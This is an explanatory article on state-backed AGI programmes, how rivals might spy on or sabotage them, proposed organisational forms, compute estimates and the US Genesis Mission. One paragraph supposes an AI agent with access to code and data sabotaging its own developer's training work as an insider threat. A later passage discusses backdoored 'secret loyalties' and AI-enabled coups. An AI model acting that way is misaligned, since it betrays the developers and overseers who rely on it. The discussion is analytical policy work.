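# Government programmes to build artificial general intelligence and the threat of sabotage

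## What counts as a government AGI programme, and what sabotage and espionage are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some governments fund, steer or protect this work, and some of their advisers want the state to run it outright. A state-backed AGI programme is an effort to build AGI under substantial government direction. Rival states have reasons to spy on such a programme and to damage it. Espionage means secretly obtaining a programme's models, methods or plans, or learning its status. Sabotage means deliberately delaying, degrading, corrupting or destroying its work, covertly or openly.

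### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring system draws on the psychology of human intelligence testing and gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. The definition deliberately excludes the combined expertise of all the specialists in an economy, which is presumably what a government interested in weapons or economic growth would care about most.

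The US Congress has been vaguer. Its annual defence act of December 2025 told senior defence officials to plan for AGI but did not define the term. Kraus (2026) reports in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the bill referred to systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". This is a lower bar than "nearly all" tasks, and a system would need only the potential to meet it.

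Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. It applies the main rival definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability or the speed of learning new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that machines had replaced human labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the definitions plainly measure different things. A government could therefore announce an AGI programme, or deny having one, largely by choosing its definition.

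*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not itself general. That may be right about intelligence, but it matters less for how states behave, since a machine with the range of a human mind would alarm a rival whether or not the word "general" fits it.

Superintelligence is more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A programme may aim only for AGI, or treat AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

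Recent American documents may use "Super Intelligence" to mean any artificial intelligence, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the new name an existing term of art, but the order gives it a different meaning. Under the order, whose text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, it means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, which would seem to cover an email spam filter. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, and the old one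 stays in force until Congress or the president replaces it.

In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, but the existing programmes carried on, according to The Vanguard USA (2026), so the term in an American office's name is not evidence of a programme to build superintelligence. Companies may start using the term too, because Trump has said that the securities regulator will make it mandatory. However, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge.

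### What an AGI effort physically consists of

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting file of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it.

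A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, which needs less computation but a good deal of human labour. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run a model. The chips that supply it sit in data centres, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most of those belonging to the largest cloud companies had power capacities above 100 megawatts. A programme also needs software, data that workers must collect, filter and clean, and people who know how to make all of it work together. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

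These ingredients differ in how well their owners can keep other people from using them, and this shapes every threat to them. A chip can do only so much work at once, so one user's computation displaces another's, and whoever possesses the chip can generally keep other people off it. Hackers may use it for a while, but the owner can expel them on discovering the intrusion. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and nobody can take the copies back. Unpublished methods and weights fall in between. A developer can keep them secret for years, but a single successful theft creates a second copy that the developer can't control.

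| Part of the programme | Can a rival copy it? | What else can a rival do to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No; a rival must buy, smuggle or manufacture its own | Disable or destroy them |
| Data centres | No | Damage the buildings, cooling or networks |
| Power supply | No | Interrupt it |
| Training software and methods | Yes | Corrupt or delete them |
| Data | Yes | Corrupt or delete them |
| Weights | Yes | Corrupt or delete them |
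| Staff | In part, since knowledge leaves with the person who has it | Recruit, coerce or harm them |

A programme's hardware can be damaged or physically stolen but not copied, while its digital parts can be both damaged and copied. Deleting a file does little harm to a developer with sound backups. Quiet corruption is worse, since the backups may contain it too. A thief who steals the weights still needs chips to run them, and far more chips to train a successor, so the thief's access to hardware limits the value of the copied material.

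### A test for state-backed AGI programmes

Governments fund AI in many ways, but few of these amount to building AGI. A state-backed AGI programme must meet three conditions at once.

- **An aim of general capability.** The people in charge intend to produce a system with roughly the range of human cognition. An AI programme for weather forecasting or protein design fails here, whatever its budget. The Genesis Mission is a doubtful case: the executive order that launched it, in the Federal Register (2025), likens it to the Manhattan Project, but the order's stated aim is scientific models and research agents.
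- **State direction or control.** The government decides what the developers build, or could order them to change course, stop or withhold the result and expect them to comply. Public money counts towards this condition when it buys that kind of say. Ordinary regulation does not count.
- **Resources on a frontier scale.** The programme can carry out training runs comparable with the largest of its time.

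The third condition has to change as the technology advances. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A programme with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 such chips the same run would take nearly eight years, so a ministry with a decree about AGI but only that many chips does not count as having a programme.

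Three invented cases show how the test works. In the first, a government gives a company cheap land and a tax exemption for an enormous data centre, and the company rents the chips to whoever pays. The resources may be on a frontier scale, but the state has no say in what the tenants do with them, so this is industrial policy. It would be a government AGI programme if the government reserved the data centre for one developer and told that developer to pursue AGI.

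In the second case, a defence ministry buys access to a model that a company has already trained and has it adapted for planning supply routes. The ministry controls how its own staff use the model but not what the company builds next, so the purchase fails the test even if the model is the most capable in existence. A contract that paid for the company's next training run and let the ministry set the run's goals would come much closer to passing.

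The third case is a laboratory with 100,000 chips, a written objective of building AGI, and a director whom the government appoints. It meets every condition, and would still do so if its buildings were privately owned or it carried a company's name, as long as the government gave the orders.

The largest publicly known efforts don't fit neatly into any of these cases. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote in 2025 that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. Those projects have the aim and the resources but lack state control. A rival's intelligence service may not care about the difference, or be able to see it. Data centres are visible in satellite photographs and large contracts appear in budgets, but aims and chains of command are much easier to hide. Private developers may therefore attract the same attacks as a state programme,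 and their experience is evidence of what a state programme would face.

### Telling espionage from sabotage

Espionage and sabotage often begin in the same way, with an intruder in a network or a disloyal employee. Both narrow the leader's advantage, but espionage does so by helping the thief catch up, while sabotage slows the victim down.

Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead of its rival. If the rival steals the weights of the leader's best model, it immediately gets a capability it would otherwise have reached in a year. The leader loses only its exclusivity, and will pull ahead again with its next model unless the rival also has the methods and compute to keep up. If the rival instead ruins a training run and delays the leader by five months, the lead shrinks to seven months but the rival acquires nothing. Every other competitor also gains five months on the leader. The world's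 most capable model arrives later too, which matters a lot to anyone who fears that model and doesn't merely want a copy.

American law and policy distinguish sabotage from espionage. Kraus notes that in the defence act of December 2025, Congress told the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also uses separate terms for using AI to gain illegal access to a computer and using it to damage one.

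Some operations are hard to classify as espionage or sabotage. An implant, which is software or hardware that an intruder hides in a system, may copy files for years and also be able to disable the system on command. The operation is espionage while the implant only copies files, and becomes sabotage when someone gives the command to disable the system. A victim that finds the implant cannot know which use the intruder intended and has to prepare for both. The victim may well stop work for weeks to clean its machines, but the operation is still espionage because the intruder did not cause that delay deliberately.

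Export controls hold a competitor back, so they would count as sabotage if effect were the only test. They differ from sabotage because the state openly refuses to sell its own country's goods and leaves the other side's property untouched. Sabotage requires interference with something the target already has or is receiving. A government that tampers with a shipment of chips before letting it through is therefore committing sabotage, but one that blocks the shipment is exercising export control. The United States has for years restricted sales of advanced computing hardware to China, though Kraus notes that the Trump administration has moved to approve some sales of high-performance chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress were pressing for stricter rules late in 2026.

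Sabotage could also come from an AI agent, with no hostile state involved. Developers increasingly use these systems, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and give them access to code and data. Suppose an agent deletes a dataset or writes flaws into the training software. This is an accident if the agent made a mistake, but "sabotage" is a fair description if the damage served some objective of the agent's own. In that case the agent is an insider threat, meaning a source of harm with authorised access, as a disloyal employee would be. It may be very hard to tell which of these happened, or to rule out that a foreign government secretly arranged the agent's behaviour. A state that guesses wrongly could retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

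The motive for attacking a programme depends on what its rivals believe it will deliver. If they expect it to give its owner what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a "strategic monopoly" on power, they also expect to be at that owner's mercy once it succeeds, and even a risky attack before then can look better than waiting. This is so even if the belief is false. The threat of such attacks is the basis of the deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

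## Ways a government could organise an AGI programme

A government that wants AGI has to decide how much of the work to take over from the companies already doing it. It can coordinate them, hire them, join them in a consortium or replace them with its own laboratory. It can also share the project with allies. The table gives the usual arrangement for each form of programme, though a contract can give the government almost any power the company agrees to.

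| Form | Who owns the weights | Who pays | Who commands | What an attacker would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination of private firms | Each company | Investors and customers | Company executives | Several companies with uneven security |
| Contracts and priority access to supplies | Usually the company, though the state may buy rights to them | Investors, and the state for what it orders | Executives, with officials setting goals for the contracted work | The same companies and their suppliers, plus a trail of contracts |
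| Public-private consortium | A joint venture, or its members under state restrictions | Investors and the state | A director who answers to a government department | One shared team and a few very large sites |
| Nationalised project | The state | Taxpayers | Officials or officers, up to the head of government | One guarded organisation that holds everything |
| Multinational project | An international body | Member states and outside investors | A board of governments | Sites and staff in several countries, and the links between them |

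### Companies under coordination or contract

In the loosest form, officials warn companies about foreign spies, ask to test new models and encourage common security standards. The companies can refuse, so the state is not directing them. A thief would target the company with the weakest security.

The best-known official proposal relies on contracts. It is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved that November. The Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China but cannot bind it. Its members called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the secret American effort that built the atomic bomb. They asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre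 companies. They also asked for a "DX" rating for AI supplies, which puts government orders ahead of those from ordinary customers.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explained that the rating would put the government first in the queue for Nvidia's chips, chips already running in American data centres, electrical transformers and the models themselves. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the power came close to command over any resource officials deemed necessary.

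The commissioners invoked the Manhattan Project but were not asking for nationalisation. Michael Kuiken, who put the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, as he said the bomb and the moon landing had. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Those details include who would own the weights and what the companies would have to deliver. The latter is unclear because the Commission defined AGI both as a system "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and as one that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

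*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes spending on the same scale but organising the work like the Apollo moon programme, which was public and civilian. Matt Chessen is a fellow at RAND, a policy research organisation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their programme would fund energy, shared data, research that companies neglect, and centres that advise small firms on adopting AI. They argue that national power comes from using a technology widely as well as inventing it, and that secret, militarised development would destroy public trust and push China into a military race.

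An Apollo-style programme would have many more participants than a secret one, giving spies more people and networks to target, though much of what the participants knew would be public anyway. Chessen and Martell expect any attempt to keep AGI knowledge secret to fail. They also want to protect the most expensive models from theft and manipulation, which implies a closed section within the open programme, but they say little about how the two would work together.

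### Consortium and nationalisation

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the cloud companies, the AI developers and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, rather than soldiers to take over the laboratories. The developers would merge into it "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). The venture's relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner mainly argues that this will happen, but he also thinks it is the only sane option.

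*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) sets out a more detailed plan. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They also toured a data centre with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses. They concluded that foreign spies had penetrated the leading laboratories, that Chinese-made components could conceal means of sabotage, and that a cheap strike could disable a data centre for months.

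This evidence is hard to assess because the Harrises quote most of their interviewees anonymously and removed many passages, leaving gaps of random length. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of the most alarming claims or tell how much is missing. The Harrises had also spent four years building a network of insiders, several of them whistleblowers, who probably worry about security more than their colleagues do. The interviews are better evidence of how experienced people would design a project than of what foreign spies have already done.

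The Harrises would put the Department of Energy in overall charge, because it has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and keeping nuclear technology from spreading. Companies would do the daily work. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving project well.

Investors would keep funding more capable models and would profit from any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises want Congress to let the project carry unspent money from one year to the next, so that a budget dispute could not freeze it.

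The Harrises would also integrate the project with an offensive counterintelligence team that would disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day. A rival that discovered this sabotage would have another reason to sabotage the programme. The Harrises accept that this risks escalation, but argue that any serious attempt at superintelligence would provoke rivals anyway.

Full nationalisation has fewer advocates. Aschenbrenner concedes that it might happen, and one laboratory researcher privately urged Jeremie Harris to recommend it. The state would own the weights, employ the researchers and pay for everything. That would be expensive. According to the Harrises, the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 per cent of the federal government's discretionary budget. One organisation would hold everything an attacker might want, protected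 by the best security the state could provide. Ball asks whether the many foreign citizens at American AI companies could work on such a project. Excluding them would close one possible route for spies but deprive the project of a lot of talent.

### A project shared among countries

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has published a plan for a multinational AGI project. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought says this approach treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project.

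Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build the models. Non-members that stopped training such models would get cheap access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

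Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent, with the remaining 23 per cent for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block these decisions but not pass them alone. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the share of votes needed for a major decision.

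Half the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, if engineers could find a way to do it. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI. Splitting the weights would also limit foreign theft, because a spy who robbed one founder's store would get only a fragment. But an attacker who gained control of one founder's kill switch might be able to stop the work without damaging anything, unless a shutdown required several founders to act together.

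Spreading a project over several countries creates another weakness if its data centres have to train one model together. Intelligence specialists told the Harrises that links between distant sites would be too vulnerable, even if they used dedicated fibre-optic cables. Forethought's note favours an international project over the alternatives, but only tentatively. It concedes that more participants could make security harder and that more bureaucracy could make the project fall behind.

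Other proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly, but they differ widely. Some people want a public laboratory that would give scientists more computing power, which need not aim at AGI. Others want a single international centre for the most dangerous AI research. Governments would fund this centre under a treaty and direct it through a council of members, and the centre would hold the model weights. CERN's physicists publish their results, however, and a "CERN for AI" that built AGI would probably have to be less open to keep control of its weights.

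### How much compute a national project could gather

In July 2025 Arden Berg and Anson Ho published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* with Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They estimated the largest training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it pooled private computing resources and spent as heavily as it had on earlier national projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to $122 billion a year in 2025, and NASA's budget reached 0.8 per cent during Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion.

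Their first method starts from the higher figure:

- Spending 80 per cent of $244 billion on hardware leaves about $195 billion a year. At 22 billion operations per second for each dollar, the first year's chips could perform about 4.3 × 10^21 operations a second.
- Chips improve by 30 per cent a year for the same money, so three years of purchases provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much, or 1.7 × 10^22.
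- Training uses only about 40 per cent of this capacity, but a less precise number format doubles the speed. That leaves about 1.4 × 10^22 operations a second.
- Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

A second method, based on Nvidia's sales trend, gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, a standard AI processor of the time, and about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10^29, roughly 500 times the largest training run then known. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought that new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government gave the project priority.

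The budget is the most outdated part of the estimate. Cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, which already exceeded the Apollo figure, and private spending rose steeply again in 2026. That money also pays for buildings and for chips that serve customers, and several competing companies control it. A government would therefore contribute more by pooling the companies' resources than by spending money. Berg and Ho thought pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute.

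The deadline also looks optimistic. A 100-day run that finished by the end of 2027 would have to begin that September, with the chips installed and the method tested. As of autumn 2026, no government was known to have started pooling the companies' chips. Berg and Ho themselves warned that developers need time for trial runs before each large increase in scale, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

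### Would one project be safer than several?

People who want a single project usually argue that a government could guard it better than it could guard several companies, and that the project would end racing between those companies, have more compute, and put somebody accountable in charge. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined most of this case in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. They concluded that the effect of centralisation was very unclear but probably harmful on balance.

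Security is the strongest part of the argument for a single government project. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could withstand a Chinese intelligence service that made stealing the company's weights its top priority, and that only a government can provide the necessary vetting, surveillance and guards. A single project would also have fewer security systems that could fail. Hadshar and Davidson accept that its weights would probably be harder to steal. But they point out that rivals would try harder and might start earlier, and that a larger project has more people and buildings to protect. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide strong security for several companies, or require it of them, though they admit that they aren't experts on this.

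The balance between one project and several also depends on whether the attacker wants to steal the work or stop it. Suppose there are three equally advanced projects, and a rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each one, independently of the others. Its chance of getting at least one copy in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, so a single project is better against theft if its own annual risk is below 27 per cent. If the rival instead has a 10 per cent chance each year of crippling each project, again independently, its chance of stopping all three in one year is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A single project with the same defences would have a one in ten chance of being stopped.

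Real projects buy from the same suppliers and may share a power grid, so they are not independent, and losing the leader matters more than losing the third-placed company. Even so, merging them reduces the risk of theft somewhat but increases the risk of sabotage. The Harrises add that a successful strike could lead to a theft, because a project that lost its fortified data centre during a race would have to stop or move its work somewhere less secure. Everyone they asked about hiding the site agreed that a project of this size would use too much energy to conceal.

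Centralisation would clearly reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could restrain separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson also note that competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect of centralisation on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooled compute gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a race would also find it harder to pause. Hadshar and Davidson expect centralisation to make the race more intense. The Harrises doubt that China could pursue superintelligence much harder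 than it already does. If they are right, an American project would provoke little extra effort.

More compute would help only if the project used it well. Bureaucracy would slow the work, and a single organisation might try fewer ideas than several competing ones. Rising costs do not make a merger inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could each train one, split the revenue equally and still make a profit. They also reject the argument that national security must eventually force a merger, because a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships.

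### The evidence for a race with China

Much of the urgency behind a national project comes from the belief that China is racing to build AGI. Kuiken told a hearing on the Commission's report that if China got there first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", according to The Washington Times (2024). Ball found no justification in the report for its leading recommendation. As far as he could tell, the nearly 800 pages did not mention AGI anywhere else, although one chapter discussed AI competition at some length. He suspected that some of the report's authors had inserted the idea to test public reaction. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China can build power plants and concentrate chips quickly.

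The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar complaint. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. The published Chinese plans he examined looked to him like ordinary industrial policy, though he did not claim that China had no AGI effort. He also found basic mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist.

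The commissioners argue more from caution than from evidence. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His colleague Randall Schriver worried more about complacency than about a lack of regulation. Leland Miller, another commissioner, defended the Commission's methods in general, saying in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that its staff often challenge commissioners whose claims they cannot support with evidence.

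Kuiken's argument is a reasonable case for preparing, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late. But it would justify a crash programme whatever China was doing, and Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to the United States, citing the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's own recommendation as evidence. The Commission has since changed its emphasis. In 2025 its first recommendation was a new agency for economic statecraft, according to LatestLY's *US-China Commission Flags 10 Urgent Recommendations for US Congress*. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models and using them cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics. China could also have a secret AGI programme, but this strategy is not evidence of one.

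### Who would control the project

Aschenbrenner favours public control of superintelligence because he thinks the head of a private company might be able to use it to overthrow the government. He argues that democracies put their armed forces under elected leaders and do not restrain the government's nuclear weapons by letting companies have their own. In his view, courts, legislatures and officers who refuse illegal orders have checked state power for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

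This is a persuasive argument against leaving superintelligence to one chief executive, but a weaker one for a single project, because a government can hold several companies to account and the institutions that Aschenbrenner trusts work partly by dividing power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work, whoever commanded those systems would need far fewer people.

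Forethought's researchers began studying AI-enabled coups as a separate subject in 2025, but Hadshar and Davidson had already explained why a single project would raise the risk of one. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems and could more easily keep them for its own use. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The project would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. A foreign saboteur might also try to plant a secret loyalty, which would then be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour the saboteur could trigger later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme outcome, in which AI advances so rapidly that the first project to build AGI in effect becomes the government of the world.

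The Harrises share this worry, although they favour a national project. They want checks on its leaders, modelled partly on the command of nuclear weapons, in place before the project produces anything dangerous. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, while officers lower down could make a narrow set of urgent ones. Overseers would talk directly to researchers rather than rely on managers' accounts, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to consult a very persuasive AI system alone. Officials could halt development after a serious security breach, or if tests suggested that people could not control the next system.

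The Harrises leave open how many people should have to approve a decision and which decisions count as major. They acknowledge that the nuclear comparison has limits. The operator of a nuclear weapon chooses a target and whether to fire, while the user of an AI system can ask it for almost anything, so the project would need a way to check the requests themselves.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what the project is allowed to do. It might train and test only basic models, then share versions close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Laws could also bar it from political lobbying or investing in the media. But they doubt these limits would last. A company in a competitive market has to sell its products to survive, whereas a monopoly project would share its models only because a policy required it, and its leaders might ignore the policy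 once they had enough power. The voting rules in Forethought's international plan are meant to solve this by giving other governments a veto, backed by physical control over part of the project.

Oversight also conflicts with security. Every additional overseer is another person who could leak secrets, but a project that only a few people understand is easier for those few to misuse. A rival could also bribe, threaten or deceive anyone with the authority to stop the work. The Harrises therefore want to test the chain of command for signs of duress or foreign influence, though they have not decided who should do this.

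## What the United States, China and other states are doing

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government runs a programme that meets all three conditions of the test: it aims for general capability, the state directs or controls it, and it has frontier-scale resources. The main efforts each meet one or two of these conditions.

| Effort | Aim of general capability? | State direction or control? | Frontier-scale resources? |
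|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (United States) | No; the aim is scientific discovery | Yes | No, though a planned supercomputer might change this |
| Leading American developers | Yes, for several of them | In part; officials have held back releases but do not choose what the companies build | Yes |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes | To a considerable degree | Unlikely |
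| DeepSeek and other private Chinese developers | Yes, for several of them | No clear evidence, though the state could probably impose it | Uncertain |
| British and EU public computing | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Gulf data centres | No | Over the buildings, but not over the tenants' research | Yes, if completed |

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Under the order, the Secretary of Energy runs the mission and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The mission's centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system meant to connect government supercomputers, secure cloud services, scientific data, robotic laboratories and AI models trained for particular sciences. The Energy Department had 60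 days to list at least 20 national problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. In the order, Trump wrote of a race for global dominance in AI but did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

The goals have grown since then, though not towards AGI. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within ten years, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. His department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects it chose in July, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. The 12 larger projects it chose in October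 will share $159 million, or about $13 million each, which is a small fraction of the cost of a leading general model. One will simulate a fusion device, and another will expand a database of RNA structures.

Much of the money quoted for Genesis has only been promised. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion. The companies' share includes computing time, model access and tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for using a model), so its cash value is hard to estimate.

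The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not yet passed a budget for the year, and the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

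These sums are far smaller than the budget of the Manhattan Project, to which Trump compared the mission. The Senate committee's ceiling is less than 0.4 per cent of the project's peak annual budget, as Berg and Ho scaled it to today's economy. The agencies' $5 billion would be about 4 per cent of that budget even if they spent it all in one year.

Genesis also depends on private companies for its most capable models. Its research agents run on frontier models from American industry, though experts from all 17 national laboratories help to adapt them, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners. In May 2026 Reflection AI, which builds models with published weights, agreed to supply the laboratories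 too, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

Genesis-Science-1, the first of a planned series of models for scientific research, is the closest thing to a state model. But a private developer, Arcee, has secured the computing power and will train the model, according to the company's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). Arcee plans to publish the weights, so a foreign spy would gain little by stealing them. A saboteur might still want to corrupt the model before its release, because many laboratories would use it afterwards.

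The mission therefore meets the condition of state control but not the other two. Its hardware could change first. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a supercomputer for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A single training run using the whole machine could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. But the department plans to share such machines among many scientists, and it would have to turn them away to train a frontier model.

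### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government has a separate, voluntary agreement with the frontier developers. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams, according to iDNES.cz (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of data centres, did not sign. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

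Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The administration has not disclosed a budget, and Trump did not indicate in his announcement what powers the task force has.

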